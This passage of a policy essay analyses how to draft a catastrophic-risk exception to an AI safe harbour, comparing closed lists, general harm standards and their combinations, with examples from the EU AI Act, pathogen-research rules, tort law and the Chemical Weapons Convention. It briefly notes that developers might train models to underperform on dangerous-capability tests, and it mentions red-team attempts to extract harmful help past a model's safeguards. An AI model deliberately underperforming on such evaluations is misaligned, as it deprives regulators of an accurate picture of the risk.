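### Why biological weapons and cyber offence are absent

Annex III mentions exam cheating and travel documents but not biological weapons or cyber offence, because it lists the purposes for which providers offer their systems. Nobody offers a system for making biological weapons, and the virology model's provider intends it for vaccine research. A list of intended uses suits products that can hurt people while doing their advertised job, but not products that a buyer might use for something else.

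The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

Legislators dealt with weapons and hacking in a separate set of duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's recitals mention lower barriers to weapons development and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks of such models. But a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The expert virology model does only one thing, so these duties don't apply to it, and Annex III, which covers narrow systems, doesn't list biological weapons. Anyone writing a carve-out for narrow systems can borrow Annex III's drafting technique but will need another source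 for the list of hazards.

### The objection to closed categories

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act departs from its own risk-based approach by sorting systems into closed categories that legislators defined in advance. Risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm is in a particular setting. Ebers therefore wants regulation to assess risk case by case, count benefits as well as dangers, and use evidence to decide which applications should carry heavier duties. Under a closed list, a low-risk system can face those duties because it belongs to a category, while an equally dangerous system just outside the category does not.

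The Act reduces the first error by letting providers claim an exemption for some listed systems that pose no significant risk. The Commission can address the second by adding uses to the annex, but that does nothing about an unlisted system already on sale.

There is still a decent case for closed categories. A closed list is cheaper when many firms have the same question, and it doesn't rely on the developer's own estimate of the risk. It also makes elected legislators, rather than officials, decide which dangers deserve special treatment.

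Ebers's demand for evidence is harder to apply to catastrophes. Recruitment software leaves a record of rejected applicants that researchers can study, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the category is drawn in the right place. Nobody has a comparable record of pandemics started with narrow AI, and a regulator that waited for one would have nothing to list. For catastrophic hazards, the more serious half of the criticism concerns systems just outside the categories, since one of those could do more damage than all the unnecessary paperwork combined.

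### How narrow to make it

US officials have tried several answers to this question in overseeing research on dangerous pathogens. In late 2011, the public learned that two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The government responded with its *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012). "Dual use" means that the same work could serve medicine or an attack. The policy was meant to give agencies a regular way to find such projects among the research they funded.

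The 2012 US policy on dual-use research of concern combined two lists. The first named 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. The second named seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, altering which hosts it infects or bringing back an extinct one. If a project involved both a listed agent and a listed effect, reviewers assessed whether its results could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat. A laboratory growing Ebola virus to test a disinfectant could proceed without this review because its work involved a listed agent but none of the listed effects.

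Requiring a match on both lists keeps an entry narrow but misses more dangerous projects. Suppose, with invented figures, that each list alone would catch 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, and that the lists err independently. Together they would catch 81 per cent of the dangerous projects and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. That is an excellent result if the missed projects are mildly worrying, but a poor one if any of them could start a pandemic. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not among the 15 agents, so an experiment to make either more transmissible fell outside the 2012 policy, however dangerous it was. In 2017 the US health department adopted a separate framework for funding research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, which covered part of this gap.

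The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2024) was meant to close the gap and merge the two schemes. It extended coverage to all agents on the federal "select agent" list, plus most others that laboratories handle at high containment, and raised the number of effects to nine. It also added a second category, with no fixed list of agents, for work reasonably expected to produce a pathogen that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease. Scientists could quickly check whether an agent was on the 2012 list, but to decide whether a project belonged in the new category, they had to predict the properties of an organism that didn't exist yet.

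The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order cited insufficient oversight and called for independent review, enforcement and a clearly defined scope, but its own definition was less clear. It kept seven outcomes much like those of 2012, dropped the list of agents, and covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that "could result in significant societal consequences".

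The 120 days ran out in September 2025 without a replacement policy. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had to work with the order's definition. It asked grant holders to identify their affected projects by the end of June and told researchers to suspend dozens of them that summer, some on tuberculosis. A laboratory that breeds drug-resistant bacteria to test a new antibiotic produces one of the seven outcomes, but careful people could disagree about whether its work could have "significant societal consequences."

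Each revision responded to a real defect in the earlier rules. The 2012 lists were easy to apply but too short, and by 2025 the text could cover nearly any dangerous experiment but gave researchers little help in recognising one. The 2024 policy looks like the best starting point for an AI list because it kept named agents for the known cases and limited the predictive test to pandemics. But it was in force so briefly that nobody knows how well laboratories would have applied it.

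### Exclusions

Tuberculosis is also an example of a good exclusion. The 2024 policy left the tuberculosis bacterium and HIV out of its widened list of agents, although laboratories handle both with great care. The 2025 order abandoned the list, which also ended that exclusion.

The exclusions in Annex III are similarly specific. The biometrics entry leaves out systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, the credit-scoring entry leaves out financial fraud detection, and an entry on identifying people at borders leaves out the verification of travel documents. The elections entry leaves out campaign-organising tools whose output voters never see directly. An inspector could check most of these exclusions by looking at what the system does. An exclusion for "legitimate research" would be far weaker, since nearly every developer of a virology model could honestly claim it.

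An exclusion can be precise and still exempt systems that a rule should cover. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that the company fine-tunes from one below the "High" danger level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The exclusion saves a good deal of work for a company that releases frequent small updates, but it would be a serious mistake in an exemption for narrow systems, because fine-tuning a harmless general model is one of the easier ways to make a specialist one.

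### Three sample entries

The following entries are illustrations. The biology entry combines a controlled object with a capability, the cyber entry names only a capability, and the grid entry names a use with a size threshold.

**Biology.** *An AI system trained on genetic or laboratory data from a pathogen in the schedule, and able to identify changes that would make that pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or more resistant to treatment. This entry does not cover a system whose only output is to accept or refuse an order for synthetic DNA.*

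The exclusion exempts the screening model that a DNA company trains on dangerous genomes. An attacker with unlimited access to the screener could submit altered sequences until one passed, so the drafter should probably limit access as well. The entry still covers a harmless hospital program that reads the genome of a patient's plague bacteria and uses only published mutations to predict which antibiotics will fail. It does not cover a model that is trained on unlisted bat viruses and can determine how to make one of them infect people. The 2012 policy had the same weakness.

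**Cyber offence.** *An AI system able to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software and to produce working attacks on them without human guidance at each step. This entry does not cover a system that reports flaws but cannot produce attacks.*

An entry for AI systems that exploit "previously unknown" software flaws would cover a system that makes everybody safer. A browser company, for example, might run one on isolated copies of its own code, where it must produce a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. The entry would miss a system that exploits publicly known flaws on every hospital computer that nobody has updated. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so the words "previously unknown" exclude a method that has already done damage. Deleting them would bring in many routine security-testing tools.

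**Grid control.** *An AI system that switches, dispatches or disconnects equipment on an electricity transmission network serving more than one million people, without a person approving each command.*

This entry avoids the "safety component" problem by naming what the system does to the network. It needs no exclusion for advisory software, which sends no commands. It covers a small program that adjusts the voltage at one substation, even if separate hardware keeps every adjustment within safe limits. But it doesn't cover a system that manages the charging of two million electric cars, because the chargers aren't on the transmission network. The company running them may think of itself as a car business, but switching them all on at once could destabilise the grid as surely as a bad command from the control room. A drafter could cover such systems by counting the megawatts a system can switch,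 wherever the equipment is connected. That version would need a new threshold, and an engineer to determine how many megawatts a given network can lose or gain at once.

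## Writing a general standard of catastrophic potential

Counting megawatts works because engineers already understand how a power network fails. For less familiar hazards, a drafter can describe the harm and leave the technology open: *the safe harbour does not cover an AI system that could cause a catastrophe*. The virology model, the vulnerability finder, the grid controller and the climate planner all plausibly fall under that sentence, and relabelling them would not exempt them. But a translation program plausibly falls under it too, if a terrorist might use it to read a chemistry manual. Nobody can apply the sentence until the terms "could", "cause" and "catastrophe" are defined.

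### Seven things to settle

| Part | What the drafter must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | How many deaths, or how much damage, make a catastrophe | An outbreak that kills 40 people |
| Probability | How likely the harm must be, and over what period | A 1 in 100,000 chance per year |
| Causal contribution | How much the system must add to the danger | A model that helps with one step of ten |
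| Baseline | What the system's contribution is measured against | Textbooks, or a rival's model |
| Misuse | Whose conduct counts | A customer, a thief or a government |
| Evidence | What is enough to show the danger | Expert opinion, a test or a past accident |
| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | The developer or the regulator |

The size of the harm is the easiest part to write. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. But a numerical threshold also requires a rule for which deaths and damage count. If a grid controller fails in January, hardly anyone dies directly from the failure, so the total depends on whether the law counts people who freeze at home over the following week.

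The baseline is harder to set, and it can decide a case on its own. Suppose the virology model raises the yearly chance of a deadly attack from 3 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, a contribution of 2 in 100,000. If a rival has already released a free model that gives attackers the same help, the new model's contribution is zero. A baseline that moves with the market therefore favors whoever releases second. It also lets the danger build up in small steps. If the law allows each model to add 1 in 100,000, ten successive models can all pass and together add 10 in 100,000. OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of about 2021 prevents this, but a rule with a fixed date eventually covers systems that add nothing to what any attacker can download. A reasonable compromise is a fixed date that the regulator can change only by a public decision.

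For misuse, drafters can borrow from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, treats this phrase as one of the Act's core notions. The phrase plainly covers a customer who ignores the instructions, but it is much less clear whether it covers a foreign intelligence service that steals the model. That may be the most important case for the virology model, and drafters who want their standard to cover theft should say so explicitly.

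### Abnormally dangerous activities

Aguirre took the phrase "abnormally dangerous" from American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises that law in Restatements, which many courts follow. Section 520 of the Second Restatement gives a judge six factors to weigh:

1. how high the risk of some harm is
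2. how great the harm is likely to be
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. how uncommon the activity is
5. how unsuitable the place is
6. how far the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community

None of the factors has a set number or weight. This is rarely a problem with explosives. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* notes that courts often call blasting the paradigm of an abnormally dangerous activity. Maine's highest court adopted section 520 in a blasting case, which Open Casebook reprints.

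Judges have disagreed more about chemicals. A railway tank car in an American Cyanamid shipment leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. Moran, the trial judge, wrote in *Memorandum and Order* that between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons escaped and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. He held the company strictly liable. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), he reasoned that the chemical was so dangerous that it created a great risk of serious harm even if a spill was unlikely, and that the yard was next to a residential neighbourhood.

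The appeals court reached the opposite result on the same shipment, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1990) records. Richard Posner, by then a judge, wrote in the opinion that tank cars leak because somebody is careless, so ordinary negligence law already gives people a reason to prevent leaks. He also worried about how far the trial court's reasoning would extend, because acrylonitrile ranked 53rd for hazard among 125 dangerous materials that railways carried in bulk, and the plaintiff's lawyer conceded that the 52 ranked above it would need strict liability too.

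The two judges disagreed more about the test than about the chemical. Moran gave most weight to how bad a spill would be, and Posner to whether care could prevent one. Section 520 allows either approach, and so would an AI standard that required regulators to "consider" severity, likelihood and available safeguards.

Posner added that abnormal danger is a property "not of substances, but of activities", which is a useful distinction for AI. A company can probably control much of the risk from a virology model with care if it sells vaccine laboratories monitored access, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall them. A standard based only on whether the model is dangerous would treat these two activities alike.

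Judges have also been reluctant to extend the category. Notes to the Illinois Courts' jury instructions cite a ruling that even the manufacture of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, is not abnormally dangerous.

The Third Restatement replaced the six factors with two conditions, which Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces in its course materials. The activity must pose a very serious and foreseeable danger to people or property "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common use. The two-condition test is easier to apply, but both conditions would cause problems in an AI carve-out.

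Read literally, a test that assumes everyone exercises reasonable care leaves out terrorism and other deliberate misuse, which is the main danger of the virology model and the vulnerability finder. The common-usage condition would release a system from control because it had become popular. If every software company ran a vulnerability finder, the finder would be exempt, even though attackers would have more copies to steal. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2024) argues that courts should drop this condition for all activities. He traces it to the first Restatement, whose drafters appear to have invented it.

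### The general duty clause

Congress had a similar drafting problem in 1970, when it passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act. No agency could write a rule for every machine and solvent in the country. The Act's general duty clause therefore requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

Courts have interpreted the clause to require the Labor Department to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that some feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it. This test goes back to *National Realty*, a 1973 appeals court case about a foreman who died when the loader he was riding on tipped over. The department lost because it hadn't shown what else the employer could have done.

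The same opinion gave "likely" a surprisingly weak meaning. A practice can qualify if it could lead to serious harm without a "freakish or utterly implausible" combination of circumstances. Under that reading, the result depends almost entirely on how grave the harm is, and a small probability is enough. A drafter who writes "likely to cause mass death" and expects judges to require a better-than-even chance could be very wrong.

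The word "recognized" matters just as much. In 2010 a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida, and the department fined the company. SeaWorld argued that its training and precautions had made close contact safe. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the citation by two votes to one, partly because those precautions and the company's incident reports showed that it knew of the danger. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented and compared the whale shows to American football and motor racing, where the risk is part of the activity. In July 2025 the department proposed to stop applying the clause to some inherently risky professional activities, such as live entertainment.

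A standard built on recognised hazards would work well for the virology model and the vulnerability finder. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that their shared features include thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A regulator could cite these policies as evidence that the companies recognised a hazard, as SeaWorld's accusers cited its incident reports. Companies would soon notice this and might write less down. The standard would also miss the climate planner until somebody in the industry had recognised its danger, so it would lose much of the advantage of a general standard.

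The burden of proof has decided cases too. In 2012 a 60-year-old worker collapsed from heat on an Ohio roof and later died. Nobody disputed that heat can kill, but in 2019 the commission that reviews workplace citations cancelled the one against the employer, A. H. Sturgill Roofing, because the Labor Department had proved neither a hazard nor a feasible remedy.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" is the closest existing law to a general hazard standard for AI. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain",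 through the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability. It counts capabilities as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it compares a model with other models rather than with what an attacker could do unaided. As the leading models improve, an older model can stop meeting the definition without becoming any safer.

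The Act's presumption about computing power makes the definition workable. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject arguments that are not well enough supported. The provider therefore carries most of the burden for models above the threshold, while the Commission has to make the case for designating models below it.

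In practice officials have also moved towards a list. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists four risks for providers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks, but the code covers these four in the most detail. A template safety policy that METR (2025) wrote for developers defines systemic risks more simply, as risks that could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm" to health, safety, security, rights or society. This wording would suit narrow systems better than the Act's, because it would not depend on how a model compares with the leading general-purpose ones. A later edition by METR (2025) draws mainly on the code and includes a section on risk tiers.

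### Two assessors, one model

Suppose a law removes the safe harbour from any system whose misuse has an expected toll above 0.1 deaths a year, calculated as the number of deaths multiplied by their yearly probability. Two assessors examine the virology model and agree that misuse could kill 10,000 people, but one estimates the yearly probability at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in a million.

| | Deaths if it happens | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | Result at a limit of 0.1 |
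|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | Covered |
| Assessor B | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | Not covered |

Both followed the law correctly. The limit corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and no accident record will show whether the model is above or below it. Statisticians would need about 300,000 years of use without a disaster, counted across all comparable systems, to say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability was below the limit.

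Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle it either. The ordinary average is 0.505 expected deaths, well above the limit. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities this far apart, is exactly 0.1, the limit itself. If the regulator weights the assessors by how much it trusts them, it should cover the model once A's weight exceeds 1/11, so a single pessimist with modest credibility can decide the case.

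A limit on expected deaths also covers hazards that nobody would call catastrophic. Software that reads X-rays and misses one fatal tumour every five years has an expected toll of 0.2 deaths a year, twice the limit. The drafter therefore has to set a harm threshold, say 1,000 deaths, and apply the probability limit only to events above it. American courts may also resist a standard that relies on such risk estimates when prison is at stake, since the Supreme Court has struck down a sentencing clause that made judges estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime.

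It helps to ask the assessors where their numbers came from. Suppose each of them multiplied three estimates:

| Step | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| A capable attacker tries in a given year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The attacker gets past the model's safeguards | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| The model's help leads to a successful attack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| All three | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

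They agree about attackers. They differ twentyfold about the safeguards and fivefold about the science, and a regulator can do something about both.

### Graded hazard levels

One remedy is to classify the system before counting its safeguards. Leaving out the safeguards raises A's estimate to 10 expected deaths a year and B's to 2. Both are far above the 0.1 threshold, so the assessors agree that the model is hazardous, and they can debate the safeguards when the developer applies for approval.

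The US Department of Energy already regulates its nuclear facilities this way. It sorts them into three hazard categories by how far serious consequences could extend if radioactive material escaped: beyond the site, within the site, or only near the release. Staff start from the quantity of material and give no credit for active safety equipment. Under the department's 1992 standard, a facility entered the lowest category with 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 and the middle one with 900 grams. Later guidance raised the lower figure to 38.6 grams, using newer estimates of radiation dose. Even people who dispute the thresholds can agree on how much plutonium a facility holds, because it can be weighed.

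Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants a similar scale for AI. He announced *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) in a news release on 17 November 2026, carried by Targeted News Service. Under the plan, the federal standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to test whether the safeguards match the risk.

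Kelly cites two templates for the scale, the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and describe laboratory practices, equipment and building design, not the microbes themselves. A laboratory chooses a level after assessing both the microbe and the planned work. For example, the CDC has recommended level 2 for routine diagnostic tests on samples containing the COVID-19 virus and level 3 for growing the virus. A nuclear-style scale would put the virology model in one category regardless of who held it. Under a biosafety-style scale, a hospital that uses the model to read patient samples could face lighter requirements than a laboratory that uses it to design new strains.

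The proposal leaves the hard part, defining the levels, to the agencies. Nobody has a unit that measures a model's knowledge of virology the way grams measure a material. The plan also covers less than a general standard would, since it names three kinds of danger and the climate planner fits none of them. The resident examiners would miss a ten-person virology company unless Congress decided that its model was among "the most advanced". Even so, people who handle plutonium and pathogens for a living would probably produce better thresholds in six months than a legislature could write in a bill.

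The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), also includes an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks.

### Tests, presumptions and safety cases

The assessors disagree most about how well the safeguards work, which a test can measure. Suppose they agree in advance on how specialists will try to extract dangerous help from the model, and both promise to use the result as their figure for the middle step.

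| Attempts that get past the safeguards | A's expected deaths | B's expected deaths | Result at a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.2 | Both say covered |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2 | 0.04 | Still divided |
| 1 in 200 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Both say not covered |

After the test, the assessors still differ fivefold over the science, so they disagree only if the result falls between 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. They have to agree on the test before it is run, because an assessor who has already seen the result can always find a reason why the specialists were too clever or not clever enough.

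Several politicians want public bodies to take on some of this work. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and others include independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release. That order makes sense, because a test result is of little use until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

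When the result is 1 in 50, whether the model stays in the safe harbour depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the risk exceeds 0.1, B's estimate may be enough to keep the model in. If the developer must show that the risk is lower, A's estimate may be enough to remove it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported talks about letting the commerce secretary request proof from developers that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would move part of this burden to them.

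A presumption shifts the burden of proof to developers only for systems that look dangerous. For example, the law might presume that a model is hazardous if it outscores most professional virologists on a published test, and let the developer offer evidence to the contrary. This burdens harmless projects less than making every developer prove safety. But it also gives developers a reason to train models to do badly on the test, so the regulator should keep some of the questions secret.

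A safety case for the virology model would have to state all three estimates from the assessors' table, with evidence for each, so that others could challenge them. It could follow the order in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which is to assess the inherent risk, apply mitigations, assess the remaining risk, and then decide whether to accept it. To make reviewers more consistent, a regulator could borrow from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other fields.

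Deciding whether to accept a risk still requires a standard. Teichmann interprets the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems using a safety engineering principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The principle also treats some risks as intolerable however much it would cost to reduce them, and a catastrophic carve-out needs that limit. Without it, a virology company could show that it had done everything practicable and still release a model that might kill a million people.

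### A sample standard

The following text is an illustration that settles all seven parts:

*A system loses the safe harbour if, without its safeguards and in the hands of anyone likely to obtain it, including by theft, it would raise the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people by at least 1 in 100,000, compared with the tools publicly available on 1 January 2026. The regulator must prove this increase, except that it may presume one if the system exceeds the published score on a test the regulator has approved for that hazard. The developer may rebut the presumption with test results that an independent examiner has verified.*

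A developer whose system is covered could still apply for approval, with a safety case based on the system's safeguards. The virology model would probably fail the approved test and quickly lose the safe harbour, as intended. The vulnerability finder might keep the safe harbour, because a cyberattack can do a hundred billion dollars of damage without killing 1,000 people. The text therefore needs a financial threshold as well. No approved test exists for the climate planner, and the regulator would have to prove a 1 in 100,000 increase for a technology that nobody has deployed.

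The phrase "without its safeguards" is a worse mistake when applied to the grid controller. Engineers surround such software with relays that disconnect equipment before it is damaged, and under this wording the regulator would have to ignore them. Almost any program that can open a high-voltage switch might then count as catastrophic. For infrastructure, the drafter should take into account protective hardware that the software cannot override, and should compare the controller with the operators and programs that ran the same network before it.

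## Joining a list to a general standard

The sample list misses the climate planner, and the sample standard handles the grid controller badly without special wording. Whether combining the two improves the rule depends largely on the word that joins them. Compared with using either alone, "and" misses more hazards and "or" burdens more harmless systems.

### Four ways to join them

A drafter has four main options:

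- Both required: the carve-out covers a system only if it matches an entry on the list and also meets the general standard.
- Either suffices: the carve-out covers a system that matches an entry or meets the standard.
- List with an exemption: the carve-out covers every listed system unless its developer shows that the risk is low.
- Illustrative list: the carve-out covers systems that meet the standard, and the list gives examples of them.

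This comparison of the options uses the three sample entries and the sample standard, now adding the financial threshold and credit for protective hardware that the standard lacked. Suppose that engineers disagree about whether the relays around the grid controller would contain a serious failure, and that nobody has an approved test for the climate planner.

| Form | Virology model | Vulnerability finder | Grid controller | Climate planner |
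|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Standard alone | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the regulator proves the danger |
| Both required | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Either suffices | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if the regulator proves the danger |
| List with an exemption | Covered | Covered | Covered until the developer proves that the relays work | Not covered |
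| Illustrative list | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear, even if the regulator proves the danger |

The results for the virology model and the vulnerability finder never change, because each of them matches an entry and also meets the standard.

The grid controller matches an entry on the list because it switches equipment on a large network without a person approving each command. That match is enough for the law to cover it if the law uses the list alone or accepts either the list or the standard. If the law uses the standard alone or requires both, the regulator must prove that the controller adds to the danger, which it can't do while the engineers disagree, so the controller isn't covered. If the law uses a list with an exemption, the burden of proof moves to the developer, and the controller stays covered until the developer settles the argument about the relays. If everybody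 knew the facts, "both required" and "list with an exemption" would cover exactly the same systems, so the choice between them decides whether the regulator or the developer loses when the evidence is poor.

The illustrative list probably covers the controller, since Parchomovsky and Stein would not let a court excuse a named example. But the operator could argue that the words "systems able to cause a catastrophe, such as grid controllers" refer only to dangerous grid controllers.

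The climate planner matches no entry on the list, so the list alone does not cover it. Neither does a law that requires both a listing and proof of danger, nor a list with an exemption, since an exemption can only remove systems. The general standard covers the planner if the regulator proves the danger, and so does a law under which meeting either test is enough. If the list is illustrative, a court might also require the planner to resemble the examples. It resembles the virology model in only giving advice, but no attacker is involved, and unlike the grid controller, it does not operate machinery.

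Whether the law joins the list and the standard with "and" or "or" also affects how many systems it wrongly covers or misses. In an invented example, 10 of 400 systems are hazardous. The list covers 80 per cent of the hazardous systems and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The standard, as officials apply it, covers 70 per cent of the hazardous systems and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the list's.

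| Form | Hazardous systems covered, out of 10 | Harmless systems covered, out of 390 |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 8 | 39 |
| Standard alone | 7 | About 20 |
| Both required | 5.6 | About 2 |
| Either suffices | 9.4 | About 57 |

Changing "and" to "or" covers 3.8 more hazardous systems and about 55 more harmless ones. If each missed hazard adds 10 million dollars of expected loss, as in the earlier example, the change is worth making unless covering a harmless system costs more than about 700,000 dollars.

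Assuming independence probably overstates the combined rule's coverage, however, because officials who apply a standard tend to worry about the same hazards as the people who wrote the list. If the officials overlooked every hazardous system that the list missed, "either suffices" would cover 8 of the 10, the same as the list alone.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, combines a general ban with a list of chemicals. Under the ban's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the treaty permits and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine intended for water treatment is therefore legal, though it would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb.

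The list is an annex with three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents and the main ingredients for the last step in making them. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (the NACWC), toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value guided the selection. The schedules determine what governments must declare and which facilities inspectors visit, but they do not define what is illegal. Inspectors also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. In the table's terms, either the list or the general standard suffices, but each has different consequences.

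Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces what happened when somebody used an unlisted agent. Chemists had written for years about novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, considered the subject in 2011 but found nothing they could confirm, and the schedules were left unchanged.

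On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a novichok and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity. The chemical was not on any of the schedules. In June it caused a second poisoning in nearby Amesbury, which killed one person.

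Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the list in April 2018, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly made the first formal proposal on 16 October. Russia responded by proposing to add five groups of chemicals. The OPCW's Executive Council accepted the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February, largely because one of the five groups didn't meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Both decisions would have stood if no government had objected within 90 days, but Russia objected to one and Burundi to the other, which sent the dispute to the full conference of member states. Russia then dropped the disputed group, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

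The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years and three months after the Salisbury attack.

| Chemical and date | General purpose criterion | Schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury agent, March 2018 | Banned as a weapon | Unlisted, so no Schedule 1 declarations or inspections |
| Salisbury agent, from 7 June 2020 | Banned as a weapon | In Schedule 1 |
| Agent used on Alexei Navalny, August 2020 | Banned as a weapon | Unlisted |

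So the attack was illegal from the start, and the delay affected only monitoring. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out what listing added. If a laboratory was already working on the newly listed chemicals and planned to continue in 2021, its government had to declare it by 2 October 2020. For a new laboratory, the government had to give at least 180 days' notice before work began. Governments also had to report past and planned work each year, notify the OPCW of transfers to other countries, and accept inspections. But the first report on past work with these chemicals only had to go back to 7 June.

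Listing the chemicals seems to have had little effect on industry. Australia's regulator, ASNO, found no past or current commercial interest in them (*Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*).

The new entries were also broad. A single family could contain about 300 billion molecules, according to a count in Kelle's paper. Even so, less than three months after the listing took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but matched none of them. Kelle concludes that no list, however long or sophisticated, will ever be complete.

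The general ban had its own weakness, since such a ban can make conduct illegal without helping anyone find the laboratory. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries used a treaty procedure to question Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with many documents that did not address the questions, and the countries did not go on to request a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool.

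An AI regime could divide the work between a list and a general standard, as the treaty does. Developers of listed systems would register before training, when notice is most useful, and an unlisted system would still lose the safe harbour if it met the harm test. The climate planner's developer wouldn't have to register, but it couldn't use the planner's absence from the list as a defence.

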